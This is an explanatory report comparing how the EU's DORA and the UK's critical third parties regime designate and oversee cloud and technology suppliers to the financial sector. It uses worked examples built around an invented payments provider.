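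Risk managers in the financial sector raised this kind of concern soon after the list appeared. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA has separate provisions for oversight outside the EU, so listing European entities does not by itself determine how far the ESAs' oversight extends. But it makes their access to the American parents depend more on those provisions and on the companies' cooperation.

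DORA deals with part of this problem by allowing financial entities to use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For the non-EU companies on the first list, that period ended in November 2026. A provider that missed the deadline could lose all its EU financial business, but this would also hurt banks that had to find a replacement quickly. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a ban that caused the disruption DORA is meant to prevent.

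Most of these companies are large enough to have had European subsidiaries for years. The rule changes nothing for the three hyperscalers on the list, because the companies that the ESAs designated are already in the EU. It matters more whether a subsidiary has staff who understand the systems and can get answers from the rest of the group. A subsidiary with little more than a postal address would give the overseers a contact but little else. The ESAs' guide lists expectations for the "corporate substance" of the office that deals with them.

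### Suppliers that the list misses

The rules explain some of the gaps in the list. SWIFT is important enough to be an obvious candidate, but it is exempt because central banks already oversee it. A specialist supplier to a few very large banks might fail the 10% test, as the worked example showed. The ESAs do not publish scores, so it is hard to tell whether a missing company was exempt, fell below a threshold or failed the second step.

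Subcontractors are harder to deal with because a bank may not know that it depends on them. DORA allows the ESAs to designate a subcontractor in its own right. The criterion on critical functions covers services that reach financial entities indirectly, and the European Commission said that the ESAs should assess subcontractors and designate them where applicable.

Suppose two software companies each serve a different 7% of banks and both run their products on the same small cloud. Neither software company reaches 10%, but the cloud supports 14% of banks. If the ESAs count these indirect customers, the cloud passes the first size test even though it has no contract with any bank. They can count them only if the registers or other data show the connection. A bank would have to know which cloud its software supplier uses and report it correctly, which is less likely the further down the chain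 a subcontractor is.

If the ESAs do not designate a subcontractor, they can influence it only through the CTPPs that use it, for example by recommending that a CTPP avoid a risky subcontracting arrangement. This again regulates a provider through its customers, though a customer like Microsoft has far more bargaining power than a small bank. This approach would not help with the small cloud in the example, because neither of its customers is a CTPP.

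## The EU's DORA: inspections, recommendations and penalties

After the ESAs designate a provider, they can demand its documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes to how it runs its services. They can fine it for withholding information or blocking an inspection, but not for refusing to make the changes. If a provider rejects a recommendation, the authorities have to put pressure on it through publicity and the banks that use it.

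### Who carries out the oversight

The EBA is the Lead Overseer for all 19 providers on the first list, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). This reflects the size of banks' balance sheets.

According to the ESAs' guide, the Lead Overseer has to assess whether a provider has sound and effective arrangements for managing the technology risk it poses to financial entities. Problems that affect only other customers are outside its remit. If a fault at Northcloud, the invented company that runs payment systems for 600 EU banks, could interrupt hospitals but no financial firm, the Lead Overseer would have no mandate to act.

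Each provider has its own joint examination team, which carries out the daily oversight. Its members come from the ESAs and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers, so some may already know the provider through that supervision. Authorities that supervise the provider under NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, can also send staff, as can one authority from the country where the provider is established. The ESAs had set up these teams by the end of 2025.

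The Lead Overseer must consult the Oversight Forum, which includes senior representatives of the national authorities, before it uses any of its powers. It also coordinates with the other two ESAs through a smaller body, the Joint Oversight Network. These consultations probably slow decisions, but they help the ESAs treat providers consistently. They also involve the national authorities early, which matters because only those authorities can order a bank to stop using a provider.

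The ESAs set each provider's yearly fee based on the estimated cost of that year's oversight and the provider's turnover. They planned to start collecting the fees in 2026. Any penalties go to the EU's general budget, so the ESAs do not gain financially from fining a provider.

### One year of oversight

The ESAs' guide to DORA sets out a yearly oversight cycle. The guide is not legally binding, according to the EBA's *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities* (2025), but it is the most detailed public account of what a provider can expect.

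The overseers begin the year with a risk assessment that covers the provider's services, the threats it faces and its controls. They use reports of past incidents and what supervisors have learned from the provider's customers. If they noticed that Northcloud had had several short failures after software updates, they would make updates a priority in its oversight plan for the year and send Northcloud the plan. Northcloud could then explain how the planned work might affect customers outside finance and suggest ways to limit the risk.

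The examination team also monitors the provider throughout the year. It meets managers and staff and collects documents such as organisation charts, technology budgets, security test reports and audited accounts.

If something unexpected happens, such as an outage, the team can ask for more information through a simple request or a request by decision. The provider does not have to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. If it receives a request by decision, it must answer in full and on time or face a penalty. A request by decision needs formal approval and the provider can appeal against it, so the overseers have good reason to try a simple request first.

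The overseers can open a general investigation, either to examine one provider or to compare how several manage the same risk. Investigators can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and ask for telephone and data traffic records. They can also interview other people who consent.

An inspection is more intrusive. Inspectors can enter offices and operational sites, examine the systems and devices behind the services that financial entities use, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They normally give reasonable notice, but can arrive without it in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

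At Northcloud, inspectors might find that engineers sometimes install an update in every data centre at once, so one faulty update could stop payments everywhere. The inspectors would send Northcloud their report to fact-check, and would discuss the main findings and possible deadlines at a closing meeting.

The Lead Overseer must issue its recommendations within three months of finishing the inspection. Before it does, Northcloud gets 30 days to show how a draft recommendation would affect customers outside finance. The overseers can decide how detailed to make their recommendations. They might recommend only that no faulty update should be able to reach every data centre, and let Northcloud's engineers work out how.

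Northcloud then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If it agrees, the overseers ask for a plan and progress reports, and may open another investigation to check the work. They expect simpler repairs to take perhaps three to six months and complex ones up to two years.

This process can be slow even if the provider cooperates. If an inspection ended on 1 June 2027, the recommendation could arrive as late as 1 September, and Northcloud could wait until 31 October to reply. With a two-year deadline, it might not finish the repair until autumn 2029.

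### What the Lead Overseer can enforce

The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), part of DORA, gives the Lead Overseer four powers. The Lead Overseer can impose a penalty to enforce three of them.

| Power in Article 35 | What it covers | Can the Lead Overseer fine a provider that refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Information | Requests for relevant information and documents | Yes, if it made the request by decision |
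| (b) Access | General investigations and inspections | Yes |
| (c) Reporting | Reports on what the provider has done about recommendations | Yes |
| (d) Recommendations | Changes to security, contract terms and subcontracting | No |

The recommendations can cover most of what makes a cloud service safe. The Lead Overseer can recommend how a provider should install security patches or use encryption. It can also recommend changing contract terms, or their technical implementation, if either might create a single point of failure for the financial sector.

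The Lead Overseer can also comment on a provider's plans to subcontract. It can recommend that the provider drop an arrangement if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work supports a critical or important function of a financial entity, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk. Even then, the provider can refuse without paying a fine.

The reporting power does not close this gap. Suppose Northcloud accepts the recommendation on updates but does nothing. The Lead Overseer can require a report and fine Northcloud for not sending one. But if Northcloud truthfully reports that it has changed nothing, it seems to have met its duty to report. The Lead Overseer would know the flaw remained but would have no direct way to get it fixed.

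The legislators intended this limit. Recital 81 of DORA describes the penalty as a way to enforce obligations on transparency and access. There is reason to be cautious about going further, because a cloud provider may run the same software for banks, hospitals and factories, and a financial regulator that ordered an engineering change could cause trouble for customers it does not oversee. According to Recital 20, DORA covers cloud providers "in the absence of" an EU framework with a digital oversight authority for all sectors. Such an authority might be better placed to give binding orders.

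Yet the limit weakens oversight where the economic case for it is strongest. A recommendation does not change who pays for a repair or who bears the loss if it isn't made. The provider may still follow the recommendation to keep its customers' trust or because the repair is cheap, but it is most likely to refuse expensive repairs that mainly protect others.

At a Paris event on DORA in December 2026, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators could eventually consider deadlines for installing security patches, as AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities (CNA). The Lead Overseer can already recommend such a deadline to a cloud provider, but fines for missing one would probably require a change in EU law.

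### How large a penalty can be

The Lead Overseer must give a provider at least 30 days to comply before imposing a penalty. The provider can see the file, except for confidential material, and respond to the findings. If the provider still has not complied, Article 35 requires the Lead Overseer to impose a penalty but lets it set the amount, based on how serious and deliberate the breach is and how far the provider has cooperated.

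The penalty runs daily until the provider complies, for at most six months. The ceiling is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. For a provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion:

- average daily turnover is €100 billion ÷ 365, or about €274 million;
- the maximum penalty is 1% of that, or about €2.7 million a day;
- over six months (about 182 days), the maximum total is about €500 million.

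The penalty is at most 1% of turnover for half a year, so the total is at most about 0.5% of the year's turnover for a provider of any size.

Article 35 is less clear about whose turnover counts. It refers to the worldwide turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider", without saying whether this includes the rest of the provider's corporate group. If a hyperscaler had a turnover of €100 billion and the European company on the ESAs' list accounted for €10 billion of that, the ceiling would be ten times higher if the whole group counted.

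| Turnover used | Yearly turnover | Maximum per day | Maximum over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group's | €100 billion | €2.7 million | €500 million |
| The European company's | €10 billion | €270,000 | €50 million |

The lower figure fits the wording better if "provider" means only the company on the list. The guide gives some support for the higher figure, because a footnote describes designated providers as "group structures" and an annex says the office dealing with the overseers should be able to pay a penalty by calling on other companies in the group.

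Neither passage settles the matter. The guide has no legal force. The annex would make sense even if the penalty depended only on the designated company's turnover, because the office that deals with the overseers may be a different company. Using group turnover would fit the purpose of the penalty better, since a large group could otherwise treat it as a minor expense. But a hyperscaler facing the higher figure would have a serious argument against it in court.

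Even the lower figure may be enough for ordinary disputes about documents. Few companies would pay €270,000 a day to avoid handing over a test report. A provider might still refuse if the document showed a flaw that could drive away major customers, knowing that the penalty ends after six months. Article 35 does not specify whether the Lead Overseer could then impose another one for the same refusal.

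The Lead Overseer must also publish each penalty, unless doing so would seriously endanger financial markets or disproportionately harm those involved. Publicity might hurt a company more than the penalty itself if it sells its services partly on trust.

### When a provider refuses a recommendation

Under Article 42 of DORA, a provider that does not want to follow a recommendation must explain why within 60 days. If the provider does not reply, or the Lead Overseer finds the explanation inadequate, the Lead Overseer must publicly name the provider and describe its non-compliance.

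From then on, the national authorities take the lead. They can warn financial entities about the risk, and the Lead Overseer can send the authorities a non-binding, confidential opinion to encourage a consistent response. As a last resort, an authority can require the entities it supervises to suspend or end their use of the service.

Customers can put pressure on a provider even before it refuses to follow a recommendation. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, will tell banks about risks identified in recommendations to their providers, according to Libnanews' *Banks: ECB to review cloud dependency*. The banks must take those risks into account. The central bank also plans, for 2027 to 2029, to review how far banks depend on cloud providers and whether they could keep critical functions running without them.

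The order to stop using a provider is hard to use against one that banks cannot replace. Suppose Northcloud's flawed update process creates a 1% chance each year of an outage that would cost its customers and the wider public €5 billion, an expected loss of €50 million a year. The same outage would cost Northcloud only €500 million, an expected loss of €5 million a year. Northcloud could repair the flaw for €150 million. The repair would pay for itself in three years for the public but in 30 years for Northcloud, so Northcloud refuses.

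Northcloud serves 600 banks, and 200 of them have no alternative supplier. Moving would cost the other 400 about €5 million each. The authorities could order the banks to leave Northcloud, or issue a milder order that bars them from starting new projects with it until it repairs the flaw.

| Order | Cost to banks | Loss to Northcloud |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using Northcloud | €2 billion for the 400 that can move; the other 200 lose their payment systems | €1 billion a year |
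| Start no new projects with Northcloud | €20 million a year in delays | €200 million a year |

Northcloud would repair the flaw at once if it believed that the authorities would order every bank to leave. But the order would cost €2 billion, not counting the harm from 200 banks being unable to make payments, and would avoid an expected loss of €50 million a year. Northcloud can calculate this too, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

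The milder order is more convincing. It would cost the banks less than the flaw costs the public. It would reduce the existing risk only if Northcloud gave in, but Northcloud would have good reason to, because it would lose more in the first year than it would spend on the repair. The guide describes the last resort as covering the "use or deployment" of a service, which seems to leave room for a ban on new projects alone.

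National authorities would still have to act together. If the authorities imposing the ban covered only a tenth of Northcloud's new sales, the company would lose €20 million a year and might decide to wait. The Lead Overseer can encourage other authorities to join but cannot force them to.

A complete ban could make sense if the danger were extreme. If the same outage had a 50% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be €2.5 billion a year, and moving the 400 banks might be worthwhile. The other 200 would still be unable to move. The authorities can make the threat of a ban more credible by making sure in advance that more banks have workable exit plans.

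Publicity could put pressure on a hyperscaler even if banks cannot leave it, because it has many customers outside finance, and some of them could move their business after reading that it had refused to correct a security weakness. The Lead Overseer would need to disclose enough about the weakness for customers to know whether to worry, but too much detail could help an attacker.

Banks can add little pressure through their own bargaining. A year after the first designations, French financial firms still found it hard to renegotiate contracts with very large technology companies, especially American ones, according to Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*. Banks have asked the European Commission for standard contract terms.

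### Inspections outside the EU

Most of the hyperscalers' senior engineers and much of their central software are likely to be in the United States, so an inspection in Europe may not answer every question. Article 36 of DORA allows the Lead Overseer to examine sites outside the EU if it cannot do its job through the provider's EU subsidiary or premises. The site must be one that the provider uses to serve EU financial entities, and the guide lists four further conditions:

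- the inspection must be necessary for the Lead Overseer to do its job fully;
- it must relate directly to technology services for EU financial entities;
- the provider must consent;
- the relevant authority in the other country must know about the inspection and raise no objection.

The ESAs also need a cooperation arrangement with that authority. They have one with the UK, under which they normally give three to six weeks' notice of an inspection, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. Some of the inspectors' EU powers do not apply elsewhere.

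The consent condition is a serious limit. When the Federal Reserve visited Amazon in 2019, Amazon reportedly negotiated over documents even though American law gave the examiners access. EU inspectors in Virginia would start from a weaker position, because Amazon could refuse consent. It would be difficult to fine a provider for refusing when the law allows it to.

After a refusal, the Lead Overseer can still reach its conclusions from the facts and documents it has, and must take the missing inspection into account in its recommendations. It can recommend extra safeguards because it could not check the existing ones. But the provider could refuse those recommendations, like any others, without being fined.

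The Lead Overseer's best alternative is to demand information in Europe. The ESAs expect a provider's EU office to have the authority and technical means to obtain information from the rest of the group, and to make the relevant staff available. If the Lead Overseer requested an American security report by decision and the European company failed to supply it, the Lead Overseer could impose a penalty and enforce it in Europe. This is partly why providers must have an EU subsidiary. According to Recital 81, the legislators wanted to avoid difficulties in collecting penalties from companies based elsewhere, and saw no suitable way to rely on foreign financial supervisors instead.

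An EU office can hand over a written policy on software updates, but inspectors might learn more from watching engineers in Seattle carry out an update. The doubts that Clancy and Pielichata reported about control over American cloud providers are therefore reasonable, though they apply more to direct inspection than to obtaining information. The ESAs can probably get many documents from an American parent through its European company, but they need the parent's cooperation to check for themselves whether the documents are accurate.

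### The first year of examinations

By the end of 2025, the ESAs had started formal contact with the providers and prepared draft plans. They planned to complete their first full cycle of oversight in 2026. According to their work programme for that year, *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (Joint Committee of the ESAs, 2025), the first examinations could lead to recommendations.

As of early December 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) do not appear to have published any findings, the number of inspections or any penalties. Their programme for 2027, published in October 2026, schedules follow-up of "any recommendations issued in 2026", in the words of The Legal 500's *The Joint Committee Of The ESAs Publish Their 2027 Priorities* (2026). It is unclear from this wording whether the ESAs had issued any.

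Little information is public partly because the regime keeps recommendations confidential unless a provider refuses one without a good explanation. The lack of published penalties or refusals might mean that the providers have cooperated, but it could equally mean that the overseers are still learning how the companies work and have not yet asked for anything difficult.

The fullest public account comes from one of the providers, the French telecoms company Orange. Alliancy reported in November 2026 that all 19 providers had been under examination since their designation. The examination of Orange had lasted a year, and the company did not expect the result before February 2027, but the ESAs had already renewed its designation for 2027.

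Séverine Zerbib, a legal director at Orange's business services division, said the examiners had needed time to understand the company. Orange had to show how it traced security flaws, raised alerts and governed its systems, and to show that its contracts with financial customers were sound. It set up a team of security, technical and legal experts and hired outside lawyers. The examiners also looked at all of Orange, not only the division that sells to businesses. Zerbib hoped future examinations would take three to five months.

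The number of points of concern had fallen from about 30 to nine after Orange worked on its governance, record-keeping and procedures. This suggests that an examination can prompt improvements before the Lead Overseer issues a formal recommendation. But the figures come from Orange, and the article does not say how serious the points were or whether the remaining nine were the hardest. A European telecoms company may also be more willing to cooperate than an American hyperscaler, so Orange's experience is only a rough guide to how Amazon or Microsoft would respond.

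By the end of 2027, the examination teams will have completed two full years of oversight. That year, the European Commission will ask the ESAs for advice on a review of DORA, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. The article mentions topics such as the criteria for designating providers and the scope of the law, but not whether recommendations should become binding.

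## The UK regime: designation, rules and sanctions

Ministers at the Treasury decide which suppliers to designate. British regulators can order a designated supplier to fix a weakness, whereas the EU's Lead Overseer can only recommend it. But the British regulators cannot fine a supplier that disobeys. Their formal sanctions are public criticism and limits on the supplier's business with financial firms.

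### The legal test

Section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), which Parliament added in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a company that supplies financial firms as a critical third party (CTP). The Treasury must believe that a failure in the company's services, or disruption to them, "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It has to consider two factors:

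- how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy or the financial system, wherever those activities take place;
- how many financial firms use the company, and of what type.

The section sets no percentages. A supplier that ran payments for only the ten largest banks would fail the 10% test under DORA, but the Treasury could easily designate it because the type of customer counts as well as the number. But a company cannot work out in advance whether it will qualify.

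The British test also covers services of every kind, while DORA covers only technology services, so the Treasury could in principle designate a company that transports banknotes.

Confidence is the least precise part of the test. One respondent to the regulators' consultation on the CTP rules wanted to remove the word from a key definition as too subjective. The regulators kept it, partly because they think operational failures are most likely to cause financial instability through a loss of confidence, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the joint policy statement that accompanied the final rules. For example, if customers of a financially sound bank could not see their balances for two days, some might withdraw their savings as soon as the system came back.

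### Why a minister decides

Designation usually begins with a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They identify candidates partly from the registers of supplier contracts that financial firms submit. New reporting rules, due to take effect on 18 March 2027, should give the regulators better information, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

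If the Treasury sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the company and usually allows three months for a written response. It must also consult the regulators, and can consult other departments. The Treasury expects to decide within about three months of the response period ending, so the whole process should take around six months. It then designates the company by naming it in regulations that neither House of Parliament debates or approves. The Treasury also tells the company which services it considers systemic, and the regulators can revise that list later.

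There is a good argument for giving the decision to a minister. The regulators can write rules for a CTP and give it orders, so if they also chose the CTPs, they could extend their own authority to almost any company that sells to banks. The Treasury's role separates deciding who is covered from deciding what they must do. The EU has no finance ministry to play that role, but the European Commission's two-step test limits the ESAs' discretion.

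However, a minister has other goals, such as attracting investment from the same technology companies, and can put off a decision. The British rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for over 18 months, while a committee of MPs urged the Treasury to act. The ESAs published their list ten months after DORA began to apply. The comparison does not prove that lobbying caused the British delay, since the Treasury also had to gather evidence on each company. But Parliament does not vote on designations, which weakens the claim that having a minister decide makes the process more accountable.

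### The nine designated companies

HM Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026 in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and they took effect on 13 July. It announced five more on 17 November. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) gives the legal names of the second group.

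| Legal entity | Main business with financial firms | Announced | On the EU's list of November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud | July | Yes |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud | July | Yes |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud | July | Yes |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud and business software | July | No, but a Dutch Oracle company is |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management technology | November | No |
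| Bloomberg L.P. | Financial data and technology | November | Yes |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | November | No |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Technology for investment firms | November | No |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November | No |

The Treasury designates whole companies, but the regulators oversee only the systemic services those companies supply to the financial sector. Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* identified BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which other institutions use to manage investments, as the subject of the designation. The regime gives the regulators no new say over how BlackRock, one of the world's largest asset managers, invests its own clients' money.

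Of the three hyperscaler companies, Amazon's is in Luxembourg, and Google's and Microsoft's are in Ireland. According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it had looked for "the most relevant entity" in each group. The regulators can also demand information from other companies in a CTP's group, so the choice restricts them less than it might seem. They could legally ask Amazon's American parent for a document directly, though the request might be difficult to enforce in an American court.

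The British list is shorter than the EU's, and the government expects it to stay short. It includes no data centre operators, telecoms companies or IT consultancies. If a designated cloud provider relies on one of these, the regulators have to deal with the risk mainly through that provider.

As in the EU, designation is not a mark of quality, and the Treasury told the committee so. It also does not make the supplier a regulated financial firm. CTPs are "under oversight, not supervision", according to the lawyer Angus McFadyen in Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

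### What the providers have said

The companies have been publicly supportive. Microsoft said it was fully committed to complying, and Amazon and Oracle said they supported the regime's aims. Google was slightly more guarded, saying the regime could improve resilience "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement".

Among the second group, Bloomberg called for a coherent approach across countries. Form3 welcomed its designation and the extra oversight, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Form3 runs its payment service on several clouds at once so the service can continue if one fails, and official scrutiny may help it persuade banks that this setup works.

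These statements reveal little about what the companies will resist, since few companies would criticise a new regulator on the day it took charge of them. The 62 responses to the regulators' consultation were more informative. The regulators reported a clear divide between suppliers, who wanted regulators to rely as much as possible on existing certificates and tests, and financial firms, which wanted suppliers to share more information and be more accountable.

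One respondent argued that there was no evidence that suppliers needed to become more resilient, and doubted that financial regulators were competent to oversee them. Another wanted to replace the detailed requirements with a statement that the supplier's practices were consistent with ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. The regulators kept the requirements, arguing that suppliers should not expect them to rely on certificates without first checking whether these dealt with risks to the whole financial system. For example, a certificate could show that a cloud provider manages passwords well, but not what would happen to the country's payments if the provider failed.

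### Six fundamental rules

The PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England have each issued their own rules for CTPs, but the three versions are identical in effect. The PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* opens with six fundamental rules. A CTP must:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act in a prudent manner;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
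5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to know.

The first five rules apply only to systemic services. The regulators had planned to apply them to everything a CTP sells to financial firms, but narrowed them because some suppliers may sell hundreds of services to the sector. They kept the wider scope for the sixth rule because they might otherwise miss important information. For example, if a cloud provider found a serious flaw in a minor reporting tool, and the same code ran in its login system, the regulators would want to know.

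The rules are broad enough to cover unforeseen problems, but their breadth also makes them harder to enforce. One respondent asked what prudence could mean for a company that does not have to meet banks' capital and cash requirements. The regulators replied with examples in their guidance, but a CTP accused of imprudence would still have plenty of room to dispute the accusation.

Two respondents wanted the regulators to hold individual managers at CTPs responsible for failures, as they can at banks. The regulators had no power to do this, because the part of the Act on senior managers does not cover CTPs.

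### Eight requirements for systemic services

The operational risk and resilience requirements are more specific. They apply only to systemic services.

| Requirement | What the CTP must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Governance | Appoint suitable people to deal with the regulators, give staff clear responsibilities, and learn from incidents and tests |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and monitor internal and external risks, and keep its methods for managing them up to date |
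| 3. Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers, and take reasonable steps to make essential subcontractors cooperate and give the regulators information |
| 4. Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to make its technology resilient, and test its defences regularly |
| 5. Change management | Assess, record, test and approve each change to a service before making it |
| 6. Mapping | Document the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service, and how they depend on one another |
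| 7. Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service, keep a plan for incidents, and coordinate its response with customers and regulators |
| 8. Termination | Prepare for an orderly end to the service, including transferring it elsewhere and returning customers' data |

Suppose the Treasury designated Northcloud, the invented payments company whose engineers sometimes install an update in every data centre at once. Under Requirement 5, the company would have to make changes in a way that "minimises appropriately" the risk of an incident. The regulators could tell Northcloud that it was breaking this rule, but its lawyers might reply that its method was appropriate.

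Under Requirement 7, a supplier can set a longer limit on downtime than its customers do. Northcloud might decide that its payment service can be down for at most four hours, while a bank that uses it has set its own limit at two. The regulators first proposed that suppliers should take their customers' limits into account, but dropped this after the consultation. Northcloud must tell the bank about the four-hour limit, and the bank must then arrange a backup for the other two hours or find another supplier.

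The regulators accept that a CTP's duties should generally follow the division of work under shared responsibility. But they point out that this division covers only the two parties to a contract, not the effects of one supplier failing many connected customers at once.

### Tests, reports and deadlines

A CTP must regularly test whether it could keep each systemic service within its maximum level of disruption in severe but plausible circumstances. It must choose scenarios that vary in type, severity and length, and that reflect its business and supply chain. Northcloud, for example, might simulate the loss of two data centres during a cyber-attack.

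It must also hold an incident exercise with a representative sample of its financial customers. The exercise tests whether everyone knows what to do after a service fails, such as whom to call and which payments to restore first. The regulators proposed an exercise every year, but the final rules require one in the first year and at least every two years after that.

When a real incident seriously disrupts a systemic service, or seriously threatens customers' data or other assets, the CTP must report it in three phases:

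- The initial report, due as soon as practicable, describes what has happened, which services and areas it affects, and how long recovery should take.
- An intermediate report follows whenever the situation changes significantly, including when the CTP resolves the incident.
- The final report, due within a reasonable time, explains the causes as far as the CTP knows them, the planned repairs and the chance of a recurrence.

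The regulators and the affected customers both receive these reports, but some details, such as the names of other affected firms, go only to the regulators. The rules set no deadline in hours, which lets engineers focus first on restoring the service but makes it harder to show that a report was late.

The regulators dropped any requirement for CTPs to disclose unrepaired security flaws. Respondents had warned that wider disclosure could help attackers. Their concern was reasonable, but the change means a bank may unknowingly rely on a service with a known flaw until the supplier repairs it or someone exploits it.

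A CTP must also assess its own compliance. The first self-assessment goes only to the regulators, but customers receive a redacted copy of each annual one. If the regulators doubt what a CTP tells them, they can require a report from an independent expert (a "skilled person") or appoint the expert themselves. These reports could be especially useful with hyperscalers, because few financial supervisors know their systems well.

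The deadlines run from the date on which the designation takes effect.

| Task | Time allowed | Latest date for the four CTPs designated in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment | 3 months | 13 October 2026 |
| Map of each systemic service | 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| Incident plan | 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| First incident exercise with customers | 12 months | 13 July 2027 |
| First annual self-assessment | A year after the interim one | October 2027 |

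Most of the other rules apply immediately. Where a rule requires changes to older contracts, the regulators expect CTPs to make them when each contract is next renewed or revised. A bank with a long contract may therefore wait years for better terms.

### Orders and sanctions

Section 312N gives each regulator a power of direction, which lets it order a CTP to do something or stop doing it. The regulator must consider the order necessary or expedient for one of its objectives, such as protecting financial stability, but it does not have to show that the CTP has broken a rule. It could therefore order Northcloud to update one data centre at a time, and could set a deadline.

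The regulator must explain its reasons, consider Northcloud's response and tell the company that it can challenge the order before a tribunal. A non-urgent order normally takes effect only after the deadline for a challenge has passed or any challenge has ended. The regulator can make the order take effect immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary.

The Act also prevents customers from claiming damages from a CTP for following a direction in good faith, if the regulator gave the direction to reduce a threat to the UK financial system. If the new update process delayed a repair that a hospital needed, Northcloud would be protected in the UK and the hospital would bear the loss. Courts in other countries might not recognise this protection, so a global provider could be reluctant to change a system that it runs everywhere.

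If a CTP disobeys a direction or breaks a rule, the regulators can publish a statement criticising it under section 312Q. Under section 312R, they can also publish a notice that:

- bans it from supplying financial firms, or bans those firms from using it;
- bans only new contracts;
- sets conditions or limits on the services it supplies.

A notice can treat different services and types of customer differently. A bank that ignored one would itself be breaking the Act.

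The chapter on CTPs gives the regulators no power to fine them. The memorandum that the UK regulators signed with the ESAs in January 2026 likewise lists only sections 312Q and 312R as the source of British sanctions. The regulators might be able to ask a court to enforce their requirements, and a company that defied a court order could face penalties for contempt, but this would be slower than a fine. The Act also excludes the usual right to sue for damages when a firm breaks regulators' rules, so a bank that loses money because a CTP broke the rules has to rely on its contract.

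In October 2022, while a committee of MPs was examining the bill, Tulip Siddiq, an opposition spokesperson on Treasury matters, asked which penalties short of a ban the regulators would have, and wanted to avoid an "all or nothing approach", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2022). The Act does provide intermediate steps, but each works through a CTP's reputation or its business with financial firms.

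As under DORA, a complete ban is almost unusable against the most important suppliers. Before publishing a notice, a regulator must be satisfied that the notice "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". But the Treasury designates a supplier because disruption to its services could threaten that stability or confidence.

Giving banks more time to move would make a ban safer. AFME, which represents large banks in Europe, asked for 18 months to carry one out, so that its members could switch suppliers without disruption. It argued that the threat of a ban would still deter a CTP, because banks rarely change critical suppliers and would be unlikely to return. But banks would remain exposed to the weakness that prompted the ban while they moved.

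A ban on new contracts is again more practical. Suppose, with invented figures, that Northcloud would have to spend £150 million to repair its update process. Each year it normally wins new contracts with UK financial firms that add £40 million to its annual profit, and customers stay for many years. A ban would cost it £40 million in the first year, £80 million in the second and £120 million in the third, because the contracts lost in earlier years would still have been earning profit. The total over three years would be £240 million, so making the repair would be cheaper.

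If the new contracts brought in only £5 million a year, the ban would cost Northcloud £30 million over the same period, and it might refuse to comply. The sanction is therefore weakest against a global company that earns little from British finance, though such a company would also have to consider how its other customers would react to an official finding that it had disobeyed a safety order.

### Binding rules and recommendations compared

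| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The ESAs |
| Can the overseers write binding rules for providers? | Yes | No |
| Can they order a repair? | Yes | No, they can only recommend it |
| Can they fine a provider for withholding information? | No | Yes, by up to 1% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Can they fine a provider for leaving a weakness unrepaired? | No | No |
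| Can authorities make financial firms stop using a provider? | Yes, if this would not threaten the financial system | Yes, as a last resort |

The British regime is better suited than DORA to expensive repairs that mainly protect other people. Northcloud can lawfully reject a DORA recommendation because the repair does not pay for itself, but it cannot refuse a British direction on that ground. Most large companies obey clear legal orders even when the penalty is small, partly because open defiance would alarm their customers and other regulators.

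The lack of a fine matters less here than it may seem. If the UK copied DORA's penalty and Northcloud had a turnover of £2 billion, it would pay at most about £10 million over six months, which would not persuade it to spend £150 million.

A fine would be more useful in disputes over information, and DORA provides one for them. If Northcloud withheld a test report, British regulators would have to choose between publishing a criticism, which Northcloud might ignore, and restricting its business, which would seem excessive for one missing document. They can also open an investigation or seek a warrant to search premises, but a British warrant does not apply in Dublin or Seattle.

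Binding orders also carry more risk for the regulator, which would share the blame if a change it ordered caused problems for customers outside finance. It would probably issue such orders rarely and only after long discussion, so the two regimes may look much alike in everyday work. The EU's overseers can be bolder because they can recommend a specific improvement without showing that the provider broke a rule, and the provider can reply that it has a better solution.

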